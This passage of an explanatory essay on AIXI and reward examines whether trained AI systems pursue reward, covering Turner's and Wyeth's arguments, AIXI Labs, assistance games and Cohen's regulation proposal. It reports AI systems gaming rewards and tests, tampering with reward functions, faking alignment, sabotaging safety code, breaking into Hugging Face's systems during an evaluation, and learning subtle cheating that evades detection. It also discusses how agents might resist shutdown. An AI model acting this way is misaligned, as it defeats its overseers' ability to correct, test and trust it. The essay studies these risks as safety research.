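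Limits on computing time make this worse, because they change which hypotheses get the most weight. Suppose a 30-bit program and a 50-bit program both fit the data, but the first needs a trillion steps and the second a million. The universal prior gives the first about a million times more weight, but a limit of a billion steps leaves only the second. Ebtekar and colleagues leave time limits to future work. They remark that even Plato might have discovered the transformer with unlimited computation, which shows how little their notion of accessibility restricts a learner without time limits. A network that uses a fixed amount of computation on each symbol may be biased towards quite different shortcuts.

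### Predicting is only half of AIXI

Even a network that matched Solomonoff induction exactly would supply only the weighted sum over programs at the right-hand end of AIXI's formula. The formula also adds up rewards and searches for the actions that maximise them, and the evidence about networks in this section does not concern those steps. That evidence is relevant to arguments about predictors, such as the malign-hypotheses argument and the theorem that a Bayesian imitator leaves an agent too much freedom. It does not directly support the claims about reward tampering or shutdown, which depend on an agent that maximises.

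A developer could add the missing half by using a network to predict the results of many possible actions and choosing the action with the best predicted result. But good prediction on average isn't enough. Suppose the agent compares 1,000 actions that are all worth 0.5, and the network values 999 correctly but values the last at 0.9. An error rate of 0.1% would hardly show up in a test of the predictor, yet the agent would choose the overvalued action every time. Solomonoff's theorem doesn't rule out such errors because it doesn't cover actions the agent never takes.

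Developers more often train a network directly with reward, without building a separate planner. Of these agents, AIQI is closest to that practice, because it also learns from returns and has no explicit model of the world. But AIQI calculates the return it expects from every action and picks the action with the highest, whereas training can make rewarded outputs more likely in a network that contains no estimate of future reward.

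## Whether trained systems pursue reward

AIXI maximises reward by definition. Developers of trained systems use reward only to adjust a network, which could learn to pursue the reward itself, the task that earned it, or something else that accompanied both during training. The argument about reward tampering assumes an agent that pursues reward and works out how to secure it. A system that pursues something else may also be dangerous, but for different reasons.

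The best-known case against treating trained systems as reward maximisers is the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* by Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who posts as TurnTrout. If Turner is right, a trained system may end up with a goal that nobody gave it. This would make the complaint by the commenter on Wyeth's essay that AIXI is "blind to inner alignment" more important.

### What reward does to a network

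Turner calls a system a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without the reward, and AIXI clearly meets this definition.

His argument is mainly about policy gradient methods, a common way to train language models with reward. In the simplest of them, REINFORCE, the system takes action a after history h and gets a reward R. Training then changes the network's weights φ by

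$$\Delta\phi = \alpha\,R\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a\mid h)$$

The gradient, written ∇, is the direction of change that makes the action more likely, and α sets the size of the step. The reward, R, only multiplies the step. Suppose a robot is equally likely to pick up a piece of trash or walk past it, and its network has one adjustable number for each action. With α = 1, a reward of 1 for picking up the trash raises the probability of doing so from 50% to about 73%, while a reward of 0 changes nothing. The update doesn't require the robot to observe, predict or represent R.

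Turner therefore thinks of reward as strengthening whatever thinking came before it. Suppose a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts trash in the can, and the robot later finds out what the button does. Training has strengthened its thoughts about trash, so it judges the plan of pressing the button itself by what would happen to the trash. Pressing the button would train it to keep pressing the button and leave trash lying around, so it declines. A realistic agent protects its utility function for the same reason.

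Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped produce the essay, adds that the robot would probably still want to control the button to stop people from changing its values. It would then act much like Cohen's agent, even though it didn't care about reward.

### Convergence proofs and selection

Textbooks contain proofs that certain reinforcement learning algorithms converge to the policy with the most reward. Turner's example is value iteration, which keeps a table of each state's value and repeatedly passes value back from each state to the states that lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world brings an enormous reward, that value eventually reaches the agent's present location in the table, and the agent sets off to get the drug. A real learner has no such table, and filling one in from experience would mean trying nearly everything, which would soon kill the learner.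 Turner therefore concludes that the proofs don't apply to real learners.

Others argue that training selects for high reward and should therefore produce systems that seek reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for leaving many descendants, yet people mostly don't try to have as many as possible. Training also selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours seeking the goal or red objects as much as seeking reward.

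Cohen's agent also faces two explanations that fit every training reward, but because it wants reward, it has a reason to test which is right. Turner's robot has no such reason, because it already wants the trash put away by the time it understands the question. Cohen's argument describes what a reward maximiser would do, while Turner doubts that training produces one.

Turner accepts that AIXI would kill everyone and then wirehead forever, unless its reward was something like a constant. He thinks this has no practical relevance to alignment, because he knows of no real training method that produces systems approaching AIXI in the limit. He guesses that whether a trained system pursues reward depends on how much of its computation consists of searching through options while it runs. *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disagrees and considers reward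 the target of a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

Some of this disagreement is about what words mean. A training algorithm can push a network towards higher reward and still produce one that aims at something else. Whether the network would tamper with its reward depends on what it aims at.

Human behaviour is the main evidence on both sides. Turner thinks people learn much as trained systems do, and most people don't organise their lives around stimulating their brains' reward circuits. But he admits that some people do care strongly about reward, and he expects that most would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. He doesn't think pleasure and the brain's reward signal are the same thing, so it is unclear how much this choice counts against his view.

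### Models that already know about reward

In a later essay, Turner withdrew his argument that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in training, before a system had any concept of reward. That may be true of a robot that starts with random weights, but a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. It may therefore already produce thoughts such as "this answer will get a high reward", which reinforcement learning can strengthen.

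Turner gives two more reasons for finding reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022. Pretraining teaches models the stereotype that clever AIs pursue reward, and a model that sees itself as a clever AI may act that way. Language models have also turned out to follow instructions well, so a developer could probably produce a reward optimizer just by telling a model to be one. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce one spontaneously.

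These concessions considerably weaken his case as it applies to language models. The equation above still doesn't require a network to represent reward, but a language model already has the concept, so the equation no longer gives us reason to think reward-seeking is unlikely.

### Wyeth's reply

In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth agrees that nobody can be sure trained systems are trying to maximise reward, but he expects them to become more like AIXI in this respect. He thinks an increasing share of their abilities comes from training with reward. A deployed model doesn't currently receive rewards as it works. But developers want systems that spend weeks on a task and keep learning throughout, and such a system would probably get many reward-based updates before it finished. It might learn to infer how well it was doing from those updates, or its developers could show it the rewards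 as text. Its history would then contain rewards, as AIXI's does, and it would have a long future to collect more.

Wyeth also argues from generalisation. Developers train systems on a very wide range of tasks, and "get reward" is a rule that works for all of them. Turner similarly concedes that if a system learns to solve mazes and write sonnets, each task strengthens its own specialised skills, but both could strengthen thoughts about reward. Wyeth concludes that a system that generalises well should come to behave roughly as AIXI does, though he describes three ways this could fail.

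A system's behaviour could change when it moves from training to deployment. If rewards no longer change its weights as they did in training, whatever it was optimising may no longer make sense, and its behaviour becomes hard to predict. Its behaviour could also change if, as already mentioned, it realises that it is embedded and stops caring about reward. It could keep collecting reward for a while to avoid correction, then act against its developers at the first good opportunity.

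The remaining possibility is that the system has only ever pursued a proxy that correlated with reward throughout training. The correlation might hold through several deployments, so that the system seems to pursue reward. It might then break when the year changes or someone gives the system a very strange prompt, and any safety plan that assumed a reward maximiser would fail.

After discussions with Cohen, Wyeth worries less about the change of goal and much less about the proxy. He compares a goal that switches on a certain date to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue", which means roughly "green until a certain date and blue afterwards". A learner that generalises well doesn't conclude that emeralds are grue. Wyeth asks why a new year would disrupt a system's goal but not its abilities.

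This argument works against a proxy that mentions an arbitrary date, but a proxy can be simple. "Do what the user asked" is about as short as "get reward" and also covers both mazes and sonnets, so a preference for simple rules doesn't favour reward. A different goal also doesn't have to damage a system's abilities. A robot that switches from collecting trash to collecting tin cans can still walk and grip as well as before. Wyeth isn't convinced that there is a problem here, but he says nobody should proceed as if there isn't one.

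### Do long-horizon learners converge towards AIXI?

AIXI Labs, a safety research organisation where Wyeth and Ebtekar work, took a stronger version of this view when it announced itself in 2026. It believes that "long-horizon continual RL agents converge towards some version of AIXI" as they become more powerful. "Continual" means that the agents keep learning after deployment. The lab says the claim needs more rigour and that it is unsure how the convergence would proceed or how close the agents would get to AIXI. Its open questions include how to model an agent that reasons about itself as it improves, and how limits on computation affect the preference for simple hypotheses.

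A commenter on the announcement distinguishes two readings of the belief. The first is that one can define a sequence of long-horizon agents that approaches AIXI. The commenter finds this plausible, and Leike and Hutter's result on approximating AIXI in the limit largely supports it. The second is that popular training methods will produce such a sequence as systems become more capable, which the commenter sees little reason to believe.

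The existence of the mathematical sequence is poor evidence about training, because nobody trains an AIXItl with ever larger limits. Developers change a network's weights until it behaves well, and many different networks behave well on the same tasks. To support the claim about training, researchers would have to compare systems of increasing ability and horizon and show that they choose reward over the task increasingly often.

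The lab's replies to other questions on the same page leave room for doubt about convergence. In one, the lab describes language models as the best known approximation of AIXI. In another, it says it won't advocate training them to be more like AIXI and, if anything, will advocate against it. If developers can follow that advice and still build very capable systems, convergence depends partly on their choices.

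Some of the lab's work doesn't depend on the claim. Wyeth provisionally takes the "modest stance" that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to express the problems of aligning a superintelligence. That could be true even if no trained system ever resembled AIXI.

### Reward as a signal

The commenter's deeper objection is that AIXI solves the wrong problem. AIXI maximises reward, but people give reward to communicate which behaviour they want. The difference hardly matters in a simple computer game, because the agent is too weak to cheat and its designers want it to maximise the score. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that in more complicated settings, maximising reward differs from doing what the designers want. Their result does not surprise the commenter, because their agents solve a problem in which reward never had to communicate anything, and so they disregard what people meant by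 it.

On this view, the real problem is an assistance game. An AXRP (2021) interview covers three papers on the idea, including *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and *The Off-Switch Game*, both by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell. An assistance game has two players, a person and a machine, who share a single objective:

$$\max\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,R(s_t,\,a^H_t,\,a^R_t;\,\theta)\Big]$$

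Here s is the state of the world, and actions marked H are the person's (human) and those marked R are the machine's (robot). The discount factor is γ, and θ stands for the person's preferences, which only the person knows. The machine has to infer θ from what the person does, including any rewards the person gives.

Suppose the machine is considering a plan that it estimates has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the machine proposes the plan first, and the person lets it continue only if the plan is good, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The machine therefore has a reason to let the person control the off switch. If the person judges wrongly 40% of the time, the advantage disappears, because the expected value of asking also falls to 2.

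If the machine tampers in this setting by holding its own number in front of the camera, it learns nothing about what the person wants, because it chose the number itself. Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learner follows a similar idea, treating reward as evidence about a hidden utility function.

A reward can mislead even when it is given in good faith. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with their beliefs about how to get it. For example, a manager who wants reliable software might reward a programmer for each test written. A programmer who treats that reward as the goal, rather than as a hint about what the manager wants, could write a thousand useless tests.

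Cohen and colleagues discuss assistance games but argue that the danger remains, because the machine may come to understand that its observations of people reach it through hardware. The commenter objects that they imagine an ideally powerful learner but give the person only the crudest way of communicating with it. The commenter also objects that they don't explain why knowing about the hardware would stop the machine from learning what people value, since people know that they see each other through their eyes and still learn what others want.

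Wyeth's essay offers a possible answer to this comment, though it wasn't written as a reply. He says that assistance games treat the person as a basic part of the problem, but a real machine has access only to something like a computer terminal. The theory then has to explain what the utility function of a terminal in the world would be. A machine that mistakes the terminal for the person could satisfy its objective by controlling what the terminal sends, which is the original problem. The commenter seems right about which problem designers need to solve, but calling it an assistance game doesn't tell them how to make the machine's objective refer to the person rather than the terminal.

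The commenter also uses the objection to explain why current systems look so little like AIXI. Developers pretrain a model on human text and then train it in short episodes with a fairly secure reward channel. Short episodes make it easier to judge what deserves reward, and pretraining makes it easier to predict how the model will generalise. The commenter argues that developers will keep these features for as long as they need them to communicate what they want, and will lengthen the horizon only if the signal still works.

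This is a plausible account of the pressure on developers, but that pressure only leads them to fix the failures they notice. If a system has an opportunity to tamper with its reward in one episode out of 100,000, developers who inspect 1,000 episodes have about a 1% chance of seeing such an opportunity. In all the other episodes, a system that pursues reward could behave identically to one that treats reward as a message.

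### What cheating reveals

Turner's later essay mostly addresses the observation that language models often cheat, which many readers took as a refutation of his claim. He replies that people use the term "reward hacking" for two things. Specification gaming means finding an unintended way to produce output that scores well, such as writing the expected answers to a set of software tests straight into the program. Reward optimization means pursuing the number itself, for example by overwriting the function that calculates it. He says the observed cheating is almost entirely specification gaming.

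*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines reward hacking as occurring when optimising an imperfect reward function leads to poor results by the true one. The definition applies whatever the system is trying to do, so it doesn't distinguish systems that pursue reward from systems that don't.

The difference shows only in situations where the possible goals recommend different actions:

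| Situation | A system that wants reward | A system that has learned to satisfy checks | A system that wants the task done |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fake solution would pass the tests | Submits it | Submits it | Solves the problem |
| It can safely edit the recorded reward | Edits it | Keeps working on the tests | Keeps working on the problem |
| It knows that no reward will follow | Has no reason to try | May still aim at the tests, out of habit | Solves the problem |

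Most evidence of cheating comes from situations like the one in the first row, where the first two systems act alike. Reading a model's reasoning may not tell them apart either. If a model writes that some action will "get higher reward", Turner points out, it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating how AIs in its training data talk, or seeking reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake.

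*Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 paper from Anthropic, looked at the situation in the second row. Researchers led a version of the company's model Claude through increasingly serious forms of cheating, then gave it the chance to change its own reward function. By Turner's count, it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, although the function was plainly broken. A model that mainly pursued reward should have done so far more often, so this is evidence against reward-seeking in that model. However, the model is now old, and the result doesn't cover systems trained with much more reinforcement learning.

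In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and, in about 12% of trials on one task, tried to sabotage code meant for safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but the other misbehaviour largely disappeared.

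A simple desire for reward doesn't explain that difference, because cheating earned reward in both versions and only its meaning in context changed. This better fits Turner's view that reward strengthens the thinking that led to it than the view that the model has a single goal of getting reward. The result still isn't reassuring about safety, since the model became dangerous anyway.

Cheating has also made it harder to measure what models can do. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, produced several estimates of how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, each treating its cheating differently, and said the figures were not robust. Such estimates measure what a model achieves and don't show its motive.

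A more serious incident followed in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how the test's scorer worked, and less by stealing the answers. They might have been interested in the scorer because they wanted a high score, or because they had learned a habit, over many training tasks, of finding out what a checker looks for.

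A score in an evaluation doesn't normally change a model's weights, so the agents probably had no training reward to gain from it, which counts against the view that they were literally seeking reward. They may have mistaken the test for training, or they may have pursued scores for their own sake. Wyeth has the same kind of case in mind when he worries that a system moved from training to deployment will keep pursuing something like reward after the reward is gone.

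Christiano's Hinton Lectures of November 2026, in the version published with Wiblin, take the more alarming view that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. In this account, the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, and differed mainly in that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles or aim to take over completely. Cohen argues that a reward maximiser eventually comes into conflict with people, so the incident at most resembles an early stage of the process he describes.

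Training can produce subtler cheating even if the system doesn't want a high score or plan around the penalty, though such cheating may look planned. Suppose an undetected cheat gets a reward of 1, a detected one gets −1, and honest work gets 0.6 on average. If developers catch 90% of crude cheats and 10% of subtle ones, crude cheating gets 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average and subtle cheating gets 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Policy gradients will therefore tend to make subtle cheating more common than honest work once the model has tried it, whether or not the model has a concept of reward.

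Turner has said he would accept that his prediction was wrong if a published result showed a system that, more than 70% of the time and across many kinds of task, chose a higher reward signal over completing the task. The system would also have to try to influence the signal itself, and the behaviour would have to come from ordinary training, without instructions or demonstrations teaching it to seek reward.

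He also asks the stricter question of whether the behaviour would appear in a model that had never read about AI, or whether researchers could show in some other way that reinforcement learning alone had caused it. A model that pursues reward because it has read that AIs do so would still be dangerous, but different reading might change its behaviour, whereas AIXI's pursuit of reward does not depend on anything it reads.

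## What a model of an ideal agent can and cannot show

Nobody has shown that trained systems come to pursue reward as AIXI does, but some arguments from AIXI don't assume that they do. Researchers use an ideal agent as an upper bound on what any machine could achieve, as proof that a certain kind of failure is possible, or as a limit that real systems approach. These uses require different assumptions, and critics sometimes attack one use when defenders are relying on another.

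### An upper bound on capability

Genewein and colleagues want to know what superintelligent machines could be like. Extrapolating from present systems might mislead them, because later systems may be very different. So they also study AIXI, which they treat as an upper limit that increasingly capable machines can approach but never pass.

The bound limits what any machine can do. For example, no machine can expect to predict a fair coin correctly more than half the time, because AIXI can't. Genewein and colleagues add limits that AIXI's definition ignores, such as the speed of light and the time experiments take.

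The bound doesn't show how close a real machine can get. Doubling AIXItl's computing power lets it consider programs only one bit longer. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, larger budgets and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Ten years of such growth would multiply it by 10 billion and let AIXItl consider programs 33 bits longer, or about four typed characters. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't show how to build a modern engine.

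Using AIXI as a bound also assumes that its measure of success is the right one. A more specialised method may beat AIXI on a given benchmark, because AIXI is best only on average over all computable environments. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the objection that this average may not be what matters in our world. They reply that excluding environments requires strong extra assumptions, and that one could instead change the universal machine to give relevant tasks more weight. But Leike and Hutter proved that the choice of machine can decide which agent scores highest, so this remedy makes the bound depend on the judgement of whoever chooses the machine.

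### Proof that a failure is possible

An agent can be dangerous because of what its designers built it to do, even if its code has no mistakes. *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2014 viewpoint in Communications of the ACM, argues that mathematical models can reveal such dangers in advance. Testing and formal verification can't do this, because they apply only to a particular system that already exists.

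"Exploratory engineering" is Eric Drexler's term for working out what the laws of physics allow before anyone has the tools to build it. In 1959 Richard Feynman pointed out that physics allowed people to write the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin, and in 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on a smaller area. A closer parallel comes from computer security. In 1973 Butler Lampson used theoretical models to identify the confinement problem, the difficulty of stopping a program from leaking the data it handles, and researchers then worked on it.

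One of the viewpoint's examples is a 2011 result by Daniel Dewey, who showed that an agent that depends on people for its reward will try to replace them with a mechanism that delivers reward more reliably. The agent's code contains no error, so this example is enough to refute the claim that a machine can harm people only through a bug or somebody's malice.

The proof can be used this way only if it is possible to build an agent with the features it relies on. AIXI itself can't be built because it is incomputable, so proponents of this viewpoint rely on computable variants and maintain that the results don't require infinite computation. They also accept that approximating AIXI may be a poor route to human-level AI, but the argument still holds because any agent that learns a model of the world and plans to maximise reward has the relevant features.

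A proof that a failure is possible doesn't show how likely it is. The comparison with Feynman is also loose, because physical law constrains every device but no law requires future AI systems to maximise reward.

### A limit that real systems approach

AIXI Labs believes that real systems become more like AIXI as they improve. If so, AIXI would be a much more informative model, but systems that are still approaching it might not share its properties. For example, Solomonoff induction learns every computable sequence, but no computable approximation of it does.

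In the comments on *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth concedes that statements about AIXI "will only hold asymptotically for real systems (at best)". He hopes to carry over only the guarantees that still hold when quantities change by a constant factor. He expects such factors would probably ruin an attempt to give a system exactly the right values, so he thinks more about control and favours a system that does little damage while it repeatedly asks people to clarify its goals.

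### AIXI Labs as a test of the method

AIXI Labs, which was announced in July 2026, is the most direct attempt to find out whether this kind of theory helps with real systems. Its core team is Wyeth, Hutter and Ebtekar. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) helps fund it through a programme called the Alignment Project. AISI's *Learning Theory*, a page from that programme's research agenda, explains the interest in such work by pointing out that a model can do well on its training objective and still act unsafely in a different setting.

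AIXI Labs has two main aims. If alignment is very hard, it wants to make the scientific case for the danger sooner, to make a pause in development more likely. If alignment is easier, it wants to develop safety measures and persuade the leading AI companies to adopt them. It considers the second plan plausible only if superintelligence also arrives somewhat later.

Strengthening a conclusion is an odd aim for research, because a lab that is 60% sure of a conclusion can't coherently expect its next experiment to make it surer on average. If it sees an even chance that the experiment will raise its confidence to 80%, the other outcome must lower it to 40%. The lab accepts this about its own beliefs but expects its work to make the danger clearer to other scientists, and it promises to publish contrary findings. That expectation is reasonable only if other scientists now underestimate the danger.

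The plan is to study variants of AIXI in theory, then apply the most promising safety measures to agents built from language models. Wyeth suggests imitating a short horizon by training a system only on short-term feedback. To imitate pessimism, engineers could add a detector for unfamiliar situations, perhaps by combining several expert models. The original proofs don't cover either substitute. BoMAI by definition optimizes only for the present episode, whereas a network trained on short-term feedback might still learn a long-term goal.

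A commenter on the lab's announcement proposes building a test agent from the Monte Carlo version of AIXI. A language model would suggest the possible actions and write the programs that calculate reward. The commenter expects the agent to be far from superintelligent but good enough for studying safety properties. The lab says it already has roughly this idea and calls it MC-AIXI-LLM.

The lab's September 2026 paper, by Ebtekar and colleagues, is theoretical and concerns prediction. AIXI Labs is advertising for a researcher to build its experimental work "essentially from scratch". The researcher would test whether language-model agents show the deception or power-seeking that the theory predicts, and report where the safety measures fail. The closest existing experiment, the one with the silent teacher, didn't test the theory directly, so it is still unknown whether the lab's method works.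 Wyeth has a personal reason to want such tests, since he admits that his earlier ideas about the limits of language models led to poor predictions.

Wyeth's "modest stance" is that AIXI is the simplest model able to express the alignment problem. This claim doesn't depend on such tests. The lab describes the problem as teaching an agent to act competently on our behalf without letting it corrupt the teaching. Textbook reinforcement learning can't express this problem because it assumes there are no traps. The lab says it would prefer to study efficient algorithms with proofs, but none exist for such general environments.

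Even if all of this is true, AIXI may not be the simplest such model. Plaut and colleagues' agents face traps and learn from a mentor without a universal prior. But their assumptions are narrower, and their agents can't represent every computable world in which a superintelligence might find an unexpected way to corrupt the teaching.

### How much access a theory should assume

Wyeth's main argument for AIXI concerns what engineers will be able to see and change inside an advanced system. Every safety theory makes an assumption about this, often without stating it. A plan that requires engineers to find an object labelled "human values" inside a network is useless if they can't. But a theory that assumes too little access misses measures that engineers could have taken. Wyeth compares several approaches on this basis:

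| Approach | What it works with | Limitation, according to Wyeth |
|---|---|---|
| Causal incentives | A diagram of causes and effects in the agent's situation | Researchers may assume that they can read the agent's own picture of the world |
| Debate | Incentives that let a weaker system judge a dispute between stronger ones | It doesn't focus on how systems generalise |
| Singular learning theory | The fine structure of a network as it learns | Nobody knows which ways of generalising to select |
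| Natural latents | The concepts a model uses, which researchers first have to uncover | Progress will be difficult |
| AIXI | A predictor that people can query but not read, with an explicit reward and planner | Training with reward doesn't produce a visible planner |

He thinks AIXI is at about the right level. A language model that has only learned to predict text is close to the predictor in the table, because people can read off its probabilities but understand little of how it computes them. He thinks engineers may plausibly one day also be able to give a system an explicit objective or a short horizon, and he wants safe designs ready by then.

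The main weakness of this argument is that training with reward doesn't produce a visible planner. Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI's design would instead suggest adding explicit search and planning to a good predictor. If developers did that, they would have roughly the access that Wyeth assumes. Otherwise, there is no obvious place in a real system to apply many of the mitigations for AIXI.

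### Is there a simple theory of intelligence?

Some critics doubt that intelligence has a simple theory. The AI researcher Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" for the opposite view in September 2018, according to the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*. A realist in this sense thinks that intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Momentum is just mass times velocity. Biologists can't calculate an animal's fitness so simply, because it depends on nearly everything about the animal and its surroundings.

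Ngo took the messiness of human brains and neural networks as a reason to doubt that a neat theory describes either. He didn't accept AIXI's one-line formula as a counterexample. AIXI works by brute force, and he compared it to physics as a description of biology. Physics applies to every cell in a rabbit, but it gives little help to a zoologist who wants to know what the rabbit will do next.

Ngo now largely holds the view he criticised. His original objection still matters for anyone who treats AIXI as a limit, since real systems could be messy at every level of ability people ever reach. It doesn't affect a possibility proof like Dewey's, which requires only that some agents maximise reward, not that all intelligent systems resemble each other. According to the wiki page, the participants also disagree about what the dispute is.

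### Could the theory make AI more dangerous?

Another objection is that research on AIXI could help people build more capable AI. One commenter on the lab's announcement calls agents like AIXI sociopathic by construction and asks what the lab would do if it discovered how to make them work.

Research on AIXI could advance AI capabilities, and the lab grants in its reply that this concern is "not entirely unfounded". It adds that only useless alignment research is completely free of this risk. Some would say that people who had thought a lot about AIXI played important roles at leading AI companies. Shane Legg, for example, studied AIXI before he co-founded DeepMind. A start-up called Q Labs also wants to build AIXI. But engineers usually produce new capabilities before anyone can explain them, and Genewein and colleagues say that this theory isn't the main source of modern advances.

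The lab is also willing to publish openly because it thinks its work probably won't have time to speed up AI development. But if superintelligence arrives too soon for the theory to help the people building it, the theory will probably also come too late to make their systems safe, which counts against the lab's own plans. The case for publishing is stronger for results that show a danger than for designs that make an agent both safer and more capable.

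### Which results carry over

Critics also complain that asymptotic results ignore constants. A theorem's guarantee may hold only after a delay of unknown length, and a real agent has to act before then. This matters more for some results than for others.

AIXI's growing confidence that it won't die depends little on constants. If each step it survives multiplies the odds of a deadly hypothesis by 0.9, making that hypothesis a thousand times more probable at the start delays this confidence by only about 66 steps. The effect of a dogmatic prior depends more on constants. In the earlier example, AIXI obeyed for a reward of 0.3 per step because it valued deviating at only 0.2. If the ordinary prior had ten times as much weight, AIXI would value deviating at about 0.71, so it would deviate and discover that the threat was empty.

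Ebtekar and colleagues propose an information vantage point that reduces the problem of constants for prediction, but not for an agent's beliefs about actions it never takes.

Results also depend on the range of environments they cover. An impossibility result that holds for the two worlds in Hutter's example also holds for any larger class that contains them. But one proved for a broad class may fail for a narrower one, and this may be true of the theorem that exploring enough is fatal. Guarantees do carry over to narrower classes, since an agent that eventually does well in every computable environment also does so in any smaller set of them.

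The theorem about exploration applies to any agent that meets the definition of strong asymptotic optimality, including a neural network if one met it. The Golden Handcuffs guarantee, however, applies only to one agent with a particular prior, and no neural network has exactly that prior.

A guarantee may not hold even approximately when its assumptions are only approximately true. With an L of about two billion, the Golden Handcuffs agent calls a mentor once it estimates about a one-in-a-billion chance of permanent loss. If a network's estimates of that chance were accurate to within one in a million, its errors could still be a thousand times as large as the threshold, so it might call the mentor constantly or not at all.

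BoMAI's reasoning leaves more room for error. It rejects a plan that loses 1 unit of reward now and gains reward only after the episode ends, and it would still reject the plan if its estimate were off by half a unit. A short horizon is therefore easier to approximate than the Golden Handcuffs trigger, provided that training can produce a system that gives no weight to later episodes.

### A policy based on the theory

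*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, turned this kind of reasoning into a policy proposal. Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell are co-authors. The proposal concerns long-term planning agents, which are algorithms designed to make plans and prefer the one that best serves a given goal over a long period. Reinforcement learners with long horizons are the main example.

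Cohen and colleagues argue that such agents have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, and that tests probably won't reveal this in sufficiently capable ones. They conclude that governments should ban developers from building these agents and strictly control the resources needed to do so. They also propose mandatory reporting.

The difficulty of testing is central to the proposal. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024) explains that testers can't easily find out whether a system would escape without giving it an opportunity to. CHAI is the research centre at Berkeley where Cohen worked. In a Center for AI Policy podcast recorded in September 2024, Cohen considers tricking the agent with a fake opportunity. He expects this to work until some agent recognises the test and behaves well to pass it. Hundreds of papers could report success with earlier agents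 without providing any evidence about that one.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during an evaluation, which supports the concern that tests can be dangerous. But the evaluation also exposed their behaviour. This is consistent with Cohen's argument, which concerns more capable agents, and it shows that testing can still reveal a great deal before agents become that capable.

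The proposed ban relies on a possibility proof and the claim that nobody knows how to build a capable long-term planner that would decline to take control, so it doesn't require real systems to converge to AIXI. Cohen says that some of the agents it would cover could be "magnificent", and that it would therefore stop some harmless systems. He accepts this loss until researchers can tell which systems are safe. To weigh the loss against the ban's benefits, a government would need an estimate of how likely the danger is, which the theory doesn't provide.

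The definition refers to what an algorithm is designed to do, so a regulator could apply it without knowing what goals the trained system has. But if Turner is right about reward, the definition would cover some systems that don't have the incentive that worries Cohen, and it could miss others that acquired a dangerous goal by accident.

Lawmakers would also have to decide how capable is too capable. Cohen suggests listing dangerous abilities and estimating the resources needed to produce them. One crude measure is the number of operations used in training, and he mentions limits from "10 to the 20 something" to "10 to the 30 something". Genewein and colleagues report that the computation in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, it would take almost 17 years to cover the gap of about ten orders of magnitude between those limits. They also report that algorithms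 have become three times as efficient each year. If that continued for five years, a fixed limit would allow systems that would have needed 243 times as much computation when the limit was set.

Cohen would exempt systems that only imitate people, however well they do it, because he expects them to do nothing radically superhuman. But his 2025 paper with Bengio and others warns that imitators could be dangerous too, which makes a blanket exemption harder to defend.

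Cohen says that some academics agree with him and that most of the rest don't engage with his argument. In his telling, they say that they don't speculate, or that another problem worries them more, without explaining why this one shouldn't worry them. His account leaves out the substantive objections to his assumptions about how agents learn and what they want.

*Position* (2025) shares the concern about existential risk but holds that the amount of computation is a poor measure of it. It proposes regulating agents according to the sequences of actions they take autonomously. Such a rule could cover a model that needed little training but became dangerous when its users let it work alone for weeks. It would also be easier to adjust than a ban on building the system. But a limit on what an agent does while it is running works only if people can enforce it, and Cohen's proposal is meant for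 agents that could prevent people from doing so.
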